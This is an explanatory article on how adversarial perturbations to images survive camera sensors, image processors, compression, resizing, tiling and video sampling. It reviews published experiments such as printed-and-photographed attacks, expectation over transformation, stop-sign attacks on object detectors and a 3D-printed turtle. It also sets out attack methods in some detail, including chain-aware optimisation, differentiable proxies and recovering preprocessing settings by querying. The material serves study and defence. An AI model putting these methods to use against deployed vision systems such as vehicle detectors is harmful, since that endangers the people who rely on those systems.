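# How adversarial image perturbations survive sensors, compression, resizing, tiling and video sampling

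## The imaging chain and what survival means

An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an image that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer about it. A classifier that correctly labels a photograph "washer" may give the perturbed copy an unrelated label, though a person comparing the two notices a little grain at most. Researchers have studied these perturbations for more than a decade, usually by adding them to the exact array of numbers that the model takes as input. Images in working systems rarely reach a model so directly. A satellite image or security camera frame has already gone through optics, electronics and several programs, and each of these changes pixel values, sometimes by more than the perturbation did. Whether the perturbation still works after these steps depends heavily on whether the attacker planned for them.

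Imaging scientists call the sequence the imaging chain. *The Imaging Chain and Applications*, a book chapter on how images form, describes the chain from the light source through the camera and processing to the display and human viewer. When the image goes to a model instead, there is no display or human viewer, and the chain ends with the program that turns a file into an array of numbers.

### One aerial photograph, from light to array

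The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) photographs the country's farmland from the air during the growing season. The USDA metadata for one recent survey, *National Agricultural Imagery Program (NAIP), Minnesota, 2025, Digital Orthorectified Images (DOQ)*, describes the processing almost step by step. Six aircraft flew at an average height of 9,409 metres. Each camera frame measures 54,400 by 8,320 pixels in four bands (red, green, blue and near-infrared), and each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground.

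*A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (Wei, Fu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the common type of camera sensor turns light into numbers. Photons free electrons in the pixel, a circuit turns the electrons into a voltage, and a converter turns the voltage into a whole number. The paper models this number as $D = KI + N$, where $I$ is the number of electrons, $K$ the gain and $N$ the sum of all the noise. Part of $N$ is shot noise, which occurs even in a perfect sensor because light arrives in separate photons and their count fluctuates. The circuit adds read noise and a small offset shared by all the pixels in a row, and the converter adds a rounding error. The Minnesota cameras have 14-bit converters, which can output 16,384 levels.

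In a phone or a car, these raw readings go straight into an image signal processor (ISP), hardware or software that turns them into a colour picture by filling in missing colours, removing noise, sharpening and adjusting tones. Manufacturers keep hardware ISPs proprietary. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) says that the behaviour of these ISPs is unknown to the user and that they are not differentiable, so nobody can directly compute how a small change in the input alters the output.

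For the aerial survey, technicians did much of the comparable work on the ground. They warped each frame onto a map using an elevation model, corrected for the atmosphere and the angle of the sun, balanced the colours and joined the frames into a mosaic. Warping involves resampling, in which software computes each new pixel from several neighbouring old ones. The technicians then cut the mosaic into map sheets with 60-centimetre pixels, each covering the same area of ground as four captured pixels. The sheets have 8 bits per band, or 256 levels. The reduction in levels need not be even. For an earlier survey, Nebraska DNR, the state's natural resources department, describes a stretch from 12 bits to 8 that operators defined piece by piece and then adjusted for individual flight strips.

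USDA next joins the sheets of each county and compresses them at a target ratio of 40:1. The US Geological Survey distributes sheets from the same programme in two formats. According to USGS's *National Agriculture Imagery Program (NAIP)*, the smaller one uses 10:1 lossy JPEG 2000, which "slightly degrades the imagery". Since 2013 those compressed copies have also used a different map projection, which implies one more resampling. Two analysts can therefore download what looks like the same photograph but get different pixels. Equipment and software also vary by contractor. MARIS's *Adams County NAIP 2025*, the record for a Mississippi county in the same programme and year, lists another make of camera and different software for alignment, rectification and colour.

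A sheet spans 3.75 minutes of latitude and of longitude, or about 8,000 by 11,600 pixels in Minnesota. Many image classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the analyst's software has to cut the sheet into tiles (roughly 1,850 at full resolution), shrink it, or do both. The last step is normalisation, in which the program rescales the pixel values, typically by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread. This step destroys nothing because it is reversible, apart from tiny arithmetic errors.

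Satellites run through much the same operations. *Super-Resolving Commercial Satellite Imagery Using Realistic Training Data* (2020) puts them in one formula,

$$y = R\big(h_p * (D(h_o * z) + n)\big),$$

in which the optics blur the scene $z$ with a kernel $h_o$, the detector samples it ($D$), the electronics add noise $n$, and ground software resamples the result ($R$) with a second kernel $h_p$. The European Sentinel-2 mission also compresses images on board, and as *Unlocking the Use of Raw Multispectral Earth Observation Imagery* (2023) notes, ground processing cannot restore what that compression discards.

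Some of these chains are getting shorter because operators want to run models on the satellite itself, on nearly raw data. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) tested how much image quality ship detectors need for this. At one-metre pixels, reducing the contrast retained in the finest recordable pattern from 25% to 0.5% lowered the score of one detector, YOLOv5s, from 0.412 to 0.327 on a standard measure of detection precision. The study trained a new detector for each setting, without repeat runs, so small differences between settings mean little. But a detector can evidently still work after the chain has removed nearly all the finest detail, along with any perturbation made of it.

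Video adds a codec and a frame sampler. A codec typically stores an occasional complete frame and rebuilds the frames in between from shifted pieces of their neighbours plus a coarsely rounded correction. A change to one frame can therefore spread to others or disappear from its own. The sampler then passes on only some of the frames, since few models process all of them. There is much less research on video. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), a survey of attacks on models that combine text with images, sound or video, tabulates 65 works, of which 4 specifically target video.

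### The perturbation and its bound

Write $x$ for the image as an array of pixel values, $f$ for the model and $d$ for the perturbation. An attack on the bare model succeeds when

$$f(x+d) \neq f(x), \qquad |d_i| \leq \epsilon \ \text{ for every pixel value } i.$$

The perturbation bound $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel value. A bound of 8/255 means that no value changes by more than 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image, about 3% of the range. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept to 16 steps or fewer in their main experiments because, they argued, people see such a change as slight noise if they notice it at all. Other studies limit the overall Euclidean length of $d$, and their figures do not convert into an $\epsilon$. Some studies count any wrong label as a success, while others require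 one particular wrong label, which is harder.

A bound also holds at only one point in the chain. A change of 8 steps in a stored file may become 2 after the software averages neighbouring pixels, or 12 after it sharpens them.

### Where a perturbation can enter

*Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018) lists "how and where" an attacker can inject a perturbation among the factors that determine whether attacks matter in practice. An attacker can mainly do so in the scene, in a file that somebody later collects, or in a feed on its way to the model.

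| Entry point | Steps still ahead of the perturbation |
|---|---|
| The scene (a print, a screen, a painted surface) | Air and optics, sensor noise, camera processing, compression, resampling, tiling or frame selection, resizing |
| A stored file that somebody later collects | Any re-encoding by the host or the collector, then tiling, resizing and normalisation |
| A feed between camera and model | Whatever lies downstream: codec, frame selection and resizing if the change precedes the encoder; little more than frame selection and resizing if it follows the decoder |

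A perturbation placed in the physical scene has the most difficulty surviving, and overhead imaging adds further obstacles. Czaja and colleagues mention haze, cloud and changes in vegetation between satellite passes. Scale is also an obstacle, because an image from the IKONOS satellite can span 11.3 kilometres, which is too much ground to repaint subtly. They therefore considered opaque patches confined to a few places. Such a patch covers a small area, but $\epsilon$ puts no useful limit on it because the pixel values within it can change completely. They tested this digitally, overlaying patches on stored satellite images and representing the sensing process with a function.

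A digital perturbation, added after capture, does not pass through the air, the lens or the sensor. How much of the rest of the imaging chain it passes through depends on where the attacker adds it. A change made to a NAIP sheet before the county-wide compression must survive a 40:1 codec, whereas a change to the delivered file only has to survive the analyst's own software.

### Knowing the weights and knowing the chain

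An attacker who has a model's weights can compute its gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each input number, and use it to find a perturbation. This is a white-box attack. An attacker without the weights can query the model and observe its answers, or compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target (a transfer attack). Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 16 assume white-box access, 36 assume none, and the rest fall in between or mix the two.

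Those labels all describe what the attacker knows about the model, not what they know about the imaging chain. The weights contain no record of the camera, the codec's quality setting or the position of the tile grid. The last steps of the chain are an exception, because developers who publish a model usually also publish the input size, resizing method and normalisation constants needed to use it properly.

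In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) give clear evidence that the two kinds of knowledge are separate. They placed the same classifier behind different camera ISPs and computed perturbations meant to fool it behind one ISP without changing its answers behind the others. They report a fooling rate of 92% against the chosen ISP. Because the classifier's weights were identical throughout, any difference between the cameras came from the chain.

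Knowing the chain also helps an attacker who lacks the model's weights. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2023) studied attacks that observe only the label the system returns. One standard attack needed a perturbation of average Euclidean length 3.7 against a bare classifier, but as much as 28.5 when a single resizing or compression step came before the classifier. An attacker can recover the step's settings by querying the system, and once the attack took the step into account, it did about as well as against the bare classifier.

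If $T$ is the chain, or the part of it that comes after the perturbation, the model's input is $T(x+d)$. A chain-unaware attack looks for a $d$ that makes $f(x+d)$ wrong, while a chain-aware attack looks for one that makes $f(T(x+d))$ wrong. When $T$ varies from one picture to the next, the attacker can compute a single $d$ that works on average over many random versions of $T$, a method called expectation over transformation. When $T$ has no usable gradient, the attacker can replace it with a smooth imitation, called a differentiable proxy. Phan and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate each ISP for this purpose.

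Kurakin and colleagues had full access to the model's weights but did not account for the camera, and they described their success rate as a lower bound on what a camera-aware attack could achieve. Similarly, if an attack that ignores the imaging chain fails, a tester can conclude only that this particular $d$ did not survive, since another $d$ of the same size might.

### Measuring survival

To measure how perturbations fared when they printed and photographed them, Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate. With $y$ for the correct label and $\#$ for a count of images,

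$$\text{destruction rate} = \frac{\#\{f(x)=y,\ f(x+d)\neq y,\ f(T(x+d))=y\}}{\#\{f(x)=y,\ f(x+d)\neq y\}}.$$

The denominator is the number of images that the model classified correctly without the perturbation but incorrectly with it. The numerator is the number of those images that the model classified correctly again after the step $T$.

Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 clean images correctly, and a perturbation fools it on 60 of those 90. After compression, the model labels 45 of the 60 correctly again. The destruction rate is 45/60, or 75%, and the model still mislabels 15 images. A second attack fools the model on only 20 images but has a destruction rate of 10%, so the model still mislabels 18 after compression. The second attack is therefore more effective after compression, even though the first fooled the model on three times as many uncompressed images. Comparing the attacks after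 compression requires both the original success rate and the destruction rate.

Compression can also cause errors by itself. If the model misclassifies the compressed clean versions of 5 of the 60 images, the perturbation may not have caused up to a third of the 15 apparent survivors. A careful study therefore reports $f(T(x))$ as a control. If the attacker wanted one particular wrong label, the formula still counts an image with a different wrong label as a survivor, even though the attack has failed.

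The measure is a poor fit for chain-aware attacks. Phan and colleagues observe that an ISP can "destroy, introduce or amplify" adversarial patterns. A perturbation computed through $T$ may have no effect on the bare model and work only after $T$ has transformed it, in which case it is not counted in the denominator. The plain success rate on $f(T(x+d))$, reported alongside the control, is the better figure for these attacks.

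### Four kinds of step

Most steps in the chain affect $d$ in one of four ways: adding randomness, applying a linear map with a null space, rounding, or selecting.

Sensor noise changes pixel values in ways an attacker cannot predict. Shot noise, for example, makes a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons on average vary by about 100 electrons, or 1%, between exposures. But shot noise is independent from pixel to pixel, while an adversarial perturbation changes thousands of pixels in a coordinated direction. This is why models err far more often on perturbed images than on images with much larger random noise. Sensor noise should therefore increase the size of perturbation an attacker needs without ruling out the attack.

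Resizing and cropping are linear maps, and blur is close to one. For a linear step $M$, $M(x+d) = Mx + Md$, so the perturbation becomes $Md$ regardless of the picture. The null space of $M$ is the set of changes for which $Md = 0$. If a resizer averages pairs of pixels, a change of +5 and −5 disappears, while a change of +5 and +5 survives at full strength. When a 1,024-pixel square is shrunk to 224, the null space contains at least 95% of the dimensions of the original image space. An attacker who knows $M$ can avoid the null space, however large it is. Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels discards 23% of the image, and Sitawarin and colleagues found that attacks unaware of the crop needed perturbations with a norm only 8–16% larger, about the increase expected from losing the part of the perturbation in the border. Blur seldom removes a pattern entirely, but it weakens fine patterns, sometimes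 enough for a later step to remove them.

Rounding erases or enlarges a small change depending on whether the change crosses a threshold. When values are rounded to the nearest 10, 42 becomes 40. Adding 2 before rounding still gives 40, so the change disappears, but adding 4 gives 50, so a change of 4 becomes a change of 10. The move from 14 bits to 8 rounds pixel values in this way. Lossy compression rounds much more coarsely, and mostly rounds the strengths of wave patterns within the image rather than single pixels. Because a rounded output is constant between jumps, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a chain-aware attacker needs a differentiable proxy for the rounding step.

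Tiling and frame sampling select which pixels the model receives together. A perturbation in a skipped frame has no direct effect, and one that straddles a tile boundary is split in two, with each part processed separately. A crop at a known position also selects pixels, but the attacker knows which ones will remain. With tiling and frame sampling, the attacker may not know the tile grid or the sampling schedule, and the system must also combine many separate outputs into one. Overlap between tiles complicates this further. The Minnesota sheets have a 12-metre margin on every side, so pixels near an edge appear in at least two sheets.

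Normalisation and mild changes of brightness or contrast belong to none of the four kinds, because they leave nearly all the information in place. Consistent with this, Kurakin and colleagues found destruction rates below 5% for brightness and contrast changes with two of their attack methods, and below 20% with the third. Most real components combine several kinds. JPEG usually averages colour detail before it rounds, and an ISP may average, round and sharpen within a single chip. The order of the steps also matters, because resampling smooths earlier noise along with the perturbation, while noise that enters afterwards reaches the model at full strength.

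## Photographing a perturbed image: sensor noise and recapture

Before 2016, nobody knew whether an adversarial perturbation would still work after someone printed the image and photographed the print. Kurakin and colleagues tested this with an office printer and a phone. Their results are old (the classifier dates from 2015), but they show that two perturbations with the same bound can differ greatly in how well they survive being photographed.

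### The 2016 experiment

"Adversarial examples in the physical world" computed perturbations for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, against Inception v3, a classifier trained on it. The clean and perturbed versions were printed on the same sheets, with QR codes in the corners, and photographed by hand in ordinary indoor light, with the phone pointed roughly straight at the page. Software then found the QR codes, corrected the perspective and cut out each picture at its original size for Inception to classify. This correction removed most of the variation in distance and angle, which became a point of contention a year later.

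They compared three attacks, none of which took the camera into account. The "fast" method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full bound, in whichever direction raises the model's error $J$:

$$d = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

The "basic iterative" method takes many small steps of this kind and recomputes the gradient after each. The "least-likely class" method also takes small steps, but towards the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability, so a picture of a dog might be classified as an aeroplane.

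The table gives the destruction rates in the photographs. Each experiment used 102 pictures. The "random" rows use pictures chosen at random. The "selected" rows use only pictures that Inception labelled correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed, with at least 80% confidence.

| Attack | Pictures | $\epsilon$ = 16 | $\epsilon$ = 8 | $\epsilon$ = 4 | $\epsilon$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
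| Fast | random | 12.5% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 61.1% |
| Fast | selected | 5.1% | 14.6% | 32.4% | 49.5% |
| Basic iterative | random | 40.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% | 71.7% |
| Basic iterative | selected | 60.0% | 64.7% | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Least-likely class | random | 72.2% | 86.3% | 90.3% | 82.1% |
| Least-likely class | selected | 87.5% | 88.9% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

The ranking is reversed on the original files, so a tester who chose the strongest digital attack would have picked the weakest one for photographs. With random pictures and a bound of 16, the least-likely class attack cut Inception's accuracy on the files to 1%, while the fast attack left it at 36%. In the photographs, accuracy under the least-likely class attack recovered to 60%, not far below the 71% for photographs of the clean prints. Accuracy under the fast attack stayed at 36%, compared with 80% for its clean prints.

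Individual cells in the table are somewhat uncertain because the samples can be small. For example, the fast attack at a bound of 16 fooled Inception on only about 50 of the random pictures, so one picture changes that destruction rate by about two percentage points. But the ordering of the three methods is the same at every bound and for both sets of pictures.

Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to "subtle co-adaptations" made by the iterative methods, meaning fine adjustments that depend on exact pixel values elsewhere in the image. The selected pictures, in which the perturbation fooled the model with high confidence, support this explanation. For the basic iterative method, these perturbations mostly survived less well than those in unselected pictures, with a destruction rate of 60% against 40% at the largest bound. For the fast method they survived better, as one would expect if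 a more confident error can withstand more degradation by the camera. Apparently the iterative method's high confidence depended on detail that printing and photographing remove. The size of the perturbation may also have mattered. The fast method changes every value by the full bound, whereas the iterative methods do not always reach it, so the fast perturbation is often larger overall at the same $\epsilon$. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

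### Sensor noise, counted in electrons

The ink, the lens, the sensor and the phone's own processing all affect a printed and photographed image, and the experiment cannot show how much damage each did. The effect of sensor noise is the easiest to calculate.

In a pixel that collects $I$ electrons on average, shot noise is about $\sqrt{I}$ electrons. Read noise has roughly the same size $r$ however much light arrives. Since the two are independent, their variances add:

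$$\sigma = \sqrt{I + r^2}.$$

If the brightest pixel value, 255, corresponds to 10,000 electrons, a perturbation of 8/255 is about 314 electrons. In a fairly dark pixel that collects 2,000 electrons, the shot noise is about 45 electrons, so the perturbation is seven times as large. Read noise of 3 electrons is negligible here.

If the scene is dim or the exposure short, full scale might correspond to only 500 electrons, and the same 8/255 is then about 16 electrons. A pixel that collects 100 electrons, with 3 electrons of read noise, has total noise of $\sqrt{100 + 9}$, or about 10.4 electrons, so the perturbation is only 1.5 times as large as the noise. In roughly one such pixel in fifteen, the noise is large enough in the opposite direction to reverse the perturbation.

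These are round numbers for illustration, and they assume that pixel values rise in proportion to the electron count. Most finished pictures have a tone curve that makes each step in pixel value correspond to fewer electrons in the shadows, so the noise there is larger relative to the perturbation. Real read noise also produces more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution predicts. When Wei and colleagues measured it on two cameras, a long-tailed distribution fitted better (in their example, the goodness of fit rose from 0.886 to 0.972, where 1 is perfect).

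### Why independent noise removes so little

Even in the dim case, noise that looks severe pixel by pixel may hardly affect the model's answer. The usual explanation treats the model as linear. The model multiplies inputs by weights and sums them, so tiny changes in each dimension add up. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) credits this explanation to Goodfellow and others. In its toy example, moving every input by 0.5 raises the probability of one class from 12% to 82%.

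Take a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights all have the same magnitude $w$. The attacker moves each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that its weight favours, so every contribution has the same sign and the total change in the score is $nw\epsilon$. Independent noise of size $\sigma$ raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others. Its typical total is only $\sqrt{n}\,w\sigma$, so

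$$\frac{\text{effect of the perturbation}}{\text{effect of the noise}} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}.$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. In the dim example, a perturbation 1.5 times as large as the noise in each pixel therefore affects the score almost 600 times as much as the noise does. Noise would need a standard deviation of about 3,100 steps to match the effect of an 8-step perturbation, far more than the 255 steps on the pixel scale.

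Row noise is an exception because every pixel in a row shares the same offset. In a trained model, this offset mostly cancels because some weights are positive and others negative. If all the weights had the same sign, the factor of 388 would drop to 15, the square root of the 224 rows.

Kurakin and colleagues have evidence that this explanation is incomplete. In a separate test on 1,000 images, with no printer or camera, they added Gaussian noise, blur or JPEG compression to the perturbed files. They report that the destruction rate for the iterative attacks could reach 80% to 90%. That range covers all three operations together, so noise alone may have done less, but a linear model would predict almost no destruction from moderate noise.

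The linear estimate fails because a network is linear only locally. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) describes a common type of network as dividing the space of possible images into a very large number of cells. Within each cell, the scores before the final conversion to probabilities change linearly, but the slope differs from cell to cell, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to what happens further away. Noise barely moves an image in any one chosen direction, but the total distance it moves the image is large. In the dim example, the noise has about two thirds of the Euclidean length of the perturbation. That is probably enough to move the image through many cells, so a perturbation tuned to the slopes in one small region can lose its effect. The fast method relies on a single slope for its one large step, which may be why its perturbations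 tolerate noise better. How far the linear estimate can be trusted therefore depends on the attack and the model, and a result for Inception may not hold for a vision-language model.

### Distance and angle

A moving camera changes the image far more than noise does. Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017) that this would protect self-driving cars from the attacks known at the time. As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera captures the sign at many sizes and from a changing angle. If a perturbation works only at some distances, the car can still stop by taking a majority vote over the classifications of recent video frames.

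They tested YOLO, an object detector, which draws boxes around objects and labels each box, whereas a classifier gives one label to a whole image. They perturbed 100 cropped photographs of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. From the nearer distance to the farther one, the destruction rate rose from 32% to 86% for an iterative attack, from 51% to 93% for L-BFGS (a slower optimisation method), and only from 78% to 82% for the fast attack. The perturbations were very strong, with a bound of 51 steps for the fast attack. They also fixed larger printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely made a mistake that they could attribute to the perturbation.

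The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres YOLO detected only 28% of the clean prints, and the published rates fit a denominator of only those 28 images. One attack survived better at the greater distance. Its coarser pattern, computed on a traffic-sign classifier with the fast method, had a destruction rate of 70% at half a metre and 22% at 1.5 metres, although the second figure seems to rest on nine images. The paper acknowledges that its angle test was brief and used only one poster, and that its attack was aimed largely at irrelevant parts of the detector's output, which might have made it weak.

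Most importantly, every perturbation in the study was made without accounting for how the image would later be captured and processed. Lu and colleagues ended by asking whether anyone could construct examples that stay adversarial under most viewing conditions.

### Expectation over transformation

The following week, OpenAI published a reply, *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), which strongly supports the first half of Lu and colleagues' claim. An ordinary perturbation made Inception label a cat as a desktop computer, and enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". On a picture a few hundred pixels wide, that enlargement shifts the edges by less than a pixel. But when Athalye included random rescaling while computing the perturbation, it worked at every size he chose.

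Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the method, which they called expectation over transformation. If $\hat y$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants and $t$ is one random version of what might happen to the picture, drawn from a chosen distribution $\mathcal{T}$, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{d}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\log P(\hat y \mid t(x+d))\big], \qquad |d_i| \leq \epsilon.$$

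Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the versions. It can't be computed exactly, but the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the program can estimate it from a sample. At each step, the program draws a few new random transformations, applies them to the current image, computes the gradient through each one and updates the image using their mean. Changes that help at one zoom level but hurt at others tend to cancel out, so the changes that accumulate are those that help under most transformations.

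Athalye and Sutskever tried to make a classifier label a picture of a cat "oil filter" at every zoom from 1 to 5, changing each pixel by at most 0.05 of its range (about 13 steps on the 0–255 scale). An ordinary attack worked only at a zoom of 1. An attack computed on five fixed zooms worked at those five but failed at others in the range. Only an attack that kept drawing new random zooms produced a picture that worked throughout. The researchers then added rotation, shifts, brightness changes and Gaussian noise to the sampling, printed the resulting images and filmed them with a phone, and the wrong labels persisted.

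In 2018 Athalye and other co-authors added larger tests and 3D objects to *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. For an object, the attacker controls the surface colours, and $t$ includes rendering the object from a random viewpoint. In the success rates below, an attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the wrong label the attacker intended.

| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, randomly transformed in software | 96.4% on average |
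| 200 simulated 3D objects, seen from random viewpoints | 83.4% on average |
| 3D-printed turtle, intended label "rifle", 100 photographs | 82% |
| 3D-printed baseball, intended label "espresso", 100 photographs | 59% |

When the classifier did not give a photograph the intended label, it usually still gave a wrong one. For example, it often labeled the turtle a revolver or a holster instead of the intended rifle. These figures therefore understate how often the objects caused some error.

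The flat-image tests included random noise with a standard deviation of up to a tenth of the pixel range, or about 25 steps, compared with about 5 steps in the dim example above (10.4 electrons out of 500). An attacker who allows for noise in this way can evidently find perturbations that tolerate much more of it than a reasonably lit sensor produces. For the printed objects, the distribution also covered large changes in brightness and shifts in each colour channel, since the 3D printer reproduced colours badly. This "crude approximation" of printing and photography, as the paper calls it, was enough for the attack to work.

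An attack can be relied on only within the range of conditions that the attacker sampled. The attacker can choose a wide range or a narrow one, as Phan and colleagues did when they tuned attacks to one camera's processor. For video, the sampled conditions can include random changes from frame to frame.

A perturbation that must work across a wider range of sizes and angles cannot depend on the finest detail, so it generally needs a larger bound, which makes it easier to see. Some of the 2018 examples were imperceptible and others plainly visible. The researchers expected that a more accurate printer, or a better model of the existing one, would have allowed smaller changes. In the extreme case, where a step replaces every pixel with a random value, no perturbation survives.

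### From classifiers to detectors

By October 2017, Lu and colleagues were examining a second attack, in which Ivan Evtimov and others had covered stop signs with printed posters and stickers, causing classifiers to misread the signs from several distances and angles. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the original videos. Both found the altered signs about as reliably as real ones.

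Lu and colleagues offered several explanations. Evtimov's group had cropped each frame closely around the sign and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it, which cancels most of the effect of distance and angle. The QR codes had done much the same for Kurakin and colleagues. A detector has to locate the sign itself and rarely places its box exactly, so the pattern reaches the labelling stage shifted and rescaled by an unpredictable amount. The detector also receives more pixels of the sign, and some of its surroundings. Lu and colleagues also pointed out that the version of OpenAI's cat made for varying angles as well as sizes had obvious artefacts.

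Lu and colleagues were right that the earlier perturbations were insufficient to fool detectors. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), which builds on the same attack method, found the same. But Lu and colleagues had claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, and within two months three of the four researchers had done it themselves.

For *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu and colleagues filmed 22 approaches to stop signs, aligned the signs across frames, and computed one pattern by averaging gradients over many frames. This is much like expectation over transformation, but with real footage instead of randomly sampled transformations. A tiny change could fool Faster R-CNN on a single image, but a pattern that worked across viewpoints had to be large, and a printed one had to be even more extreme. Of three printed signs, only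 the most heavily altered was effective. Faster R-CNN detected it in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for an ordinary sign nearby, even though the ordinary sign was smaller, which should have made it harder to detect.

Lu and colleagues then shrank the images to half size and enlarged them again. After this, the detector found all 10 signs that carried a tiny single-image perturbation. Resizing barely weakened the patterns computed across viewpoints. With one of them, the detector found the sign in 8 of 110 frames, up from 1. Lu and colleagues suggested that tiny perturbations work by "numerical accumulation", which is fragile, while obvious ones trigger the network's ordinary pattern recognition. This hypothesis fits the 2016 results and suggests that the linear arithmetic mainly describes the kind of perturbation that cameras tend to destroy.

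In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) applied expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN, with full access to the weights. They photographed printed stop signs indoors from 15 combinations of distance and angle. One of three conspicuous patterns made the detector report a person in 87% of the photographs, and a fainter version did so in 13%. The two versions came from different printers, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. All three conspicuous patterns failed at a viewing angle of 60 degrees, which Chen and colleagues attribute to not having simulated the resulting distortion.

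They also drove towards the signs, with a real stop sign alongside as a control. The detector found the real sign in all 405 video frames. It recognised the altered sign in one frame, detected it as a person in 190 and missed it in the other 214. The majority vote that Lu and colleagues had proposed in July 2017 would have failed. But the patterns did not transfer well to other detectors. Seven other models were tested on 15 photographs of a sign designed to cause any kind of error, and each still found a stop sign in at least 12 of them.

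Changes in distance and angle defeat perturbations unless the perturbations were computed to withstand them, which is possible at least when the attacker has the model's weights and accepts a visible pattern. Chen and colleagues describe their signs as overt and think a person would probably notice the changes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects that Evtimov's signs are "far from subtle" and that putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down takes much less expertise. That objection seems hard to answer if the attacker only wants the sign to go unseen, but a perturbation can also make a detector report a person, which a bag cannot do.

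### Recapture tests from 2025

The tradeoff between robustness and visibility persists. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) observes that physical attacks are often more conspicuous than digital ones because they have to keep working as lighting, pose and distance change. *CAPAA* (2025) includes both robustness and visibility in its scoring. Its attack projects a pattern onto an object, and the test moves the camera by up to 30 degrees to either side and changes the focal length. An attack counts as successful only if the projection also stays within a visibility limit, which makes results easier to compare than success rates alone.

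In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), researchers printed traffic signs with perturbed patches and photographed them from several distances and angles. All four of their classifiers read the clean signs correctly under the same conditions. Close to 80% of the attacks succeeded on the model they were computed for. Success fell as the camera moved away, but angle made little difference.

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) measures the capture step directly, using an iPhone 16, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera. The researchers photographed an unchanging laboratory scene four times with each camera, at 30-second intervals. In one pair of consecutive frames, about 72% of the pixels differed, and the largest difference was 96 steps out of 255. That maximum is twelve times a perturbation bound of 8, but most pixels differed by less,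 and the differences reflect the camera's own processing and anything else that shifted between shots, as well as sensor noise. Printed patches also differed markedly from their digital originals. The paper concludes that attackers must compute patches in the physical domain, with a real camera in the loop, but its measurements don't establish this. Athalye and his co-authors computed the turtle entirely in simulation, printed it with badly wrong colours, and still got the label they wanted in 82 of 100 photographs.

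## Camera processing hardware: one attack on different cameras

Athalye and his co-authors never modelled the image signal processor (ISP) in the camera that photographed their turtle, but the turtle's pattern was strong enough to survive it. A fainter perturbation is less likely to survive. How much of it remains in the finished picture depends on the ISP, and two cameras pointed at the same scene can treat it very differently.

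### What an ISP does to a small change

In most cameras, a mosaic of colour filters covers the sensor, so each pixel measures only red, green or blue. In the common Bayer layout, half the pixels are green, a quarter red and a quarter blue. Phan and colleagues' supplement lists the typical processing steps in order: white balance (a separate multiplier for each colour), demosaicing (filling in the two missing colours at every pixel), denoising, colour and tone adjustment, and compression.

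The simplest kind of demosaicing fills each gap with the average of the nearest measured values of that colour. It leaves the measured values unchanged, so a change to the raw data survives this step and spreads to neighbouring pixels. Adding 8 to one red pixel also adds 4 to the red value of each of the four pixels that share an edge with it, and 2 to each of the four at its corners.

Demosaicing can turn a fine pattern into an even tint. Suppose the raw values go up by 5 and down by 5 in a chessboard pattern, the finest the sensor can record. In the Bayer layout, the red and blue pixels are all on the squares that went up, and the green pixels are on those that went down. After demosaicing, red and blue are 5 too high everywhere and green is 5 too low. This gives the image an even magenta tint, which a denoiser will not remove.

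A bilateral filter, a standard denoiser, averages each pixel with its neighbours but gives little weight to neighbours with very different values, which keeps edges sharp. With the settings Phan and colleagues used in one of their ISPs, the filter weakens faint stripes two pixels wide, alternating between +8 and −8 steps, to about 3 steps. Equally faint stripes 20 pixels wide keep nearly their full strength except at the borders. Stripes of ±50 steps pass almost intact at either width, because the filter hardly averages across such a large difference. This is one reason conspicuous patterns survive cameras better than faint ones.

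Tone mapping rescales a change according to the pixel's brightness. On a common tone curve (an exponent of 1/2.2), a small change to a pixel at 5% of full scale more than doubles as a share of the full range, while the same change at 80% shrinks by about half. Sharpening increases each pixel's difference from its neighbors, so it amplifies fine detail that denoising has reduced.

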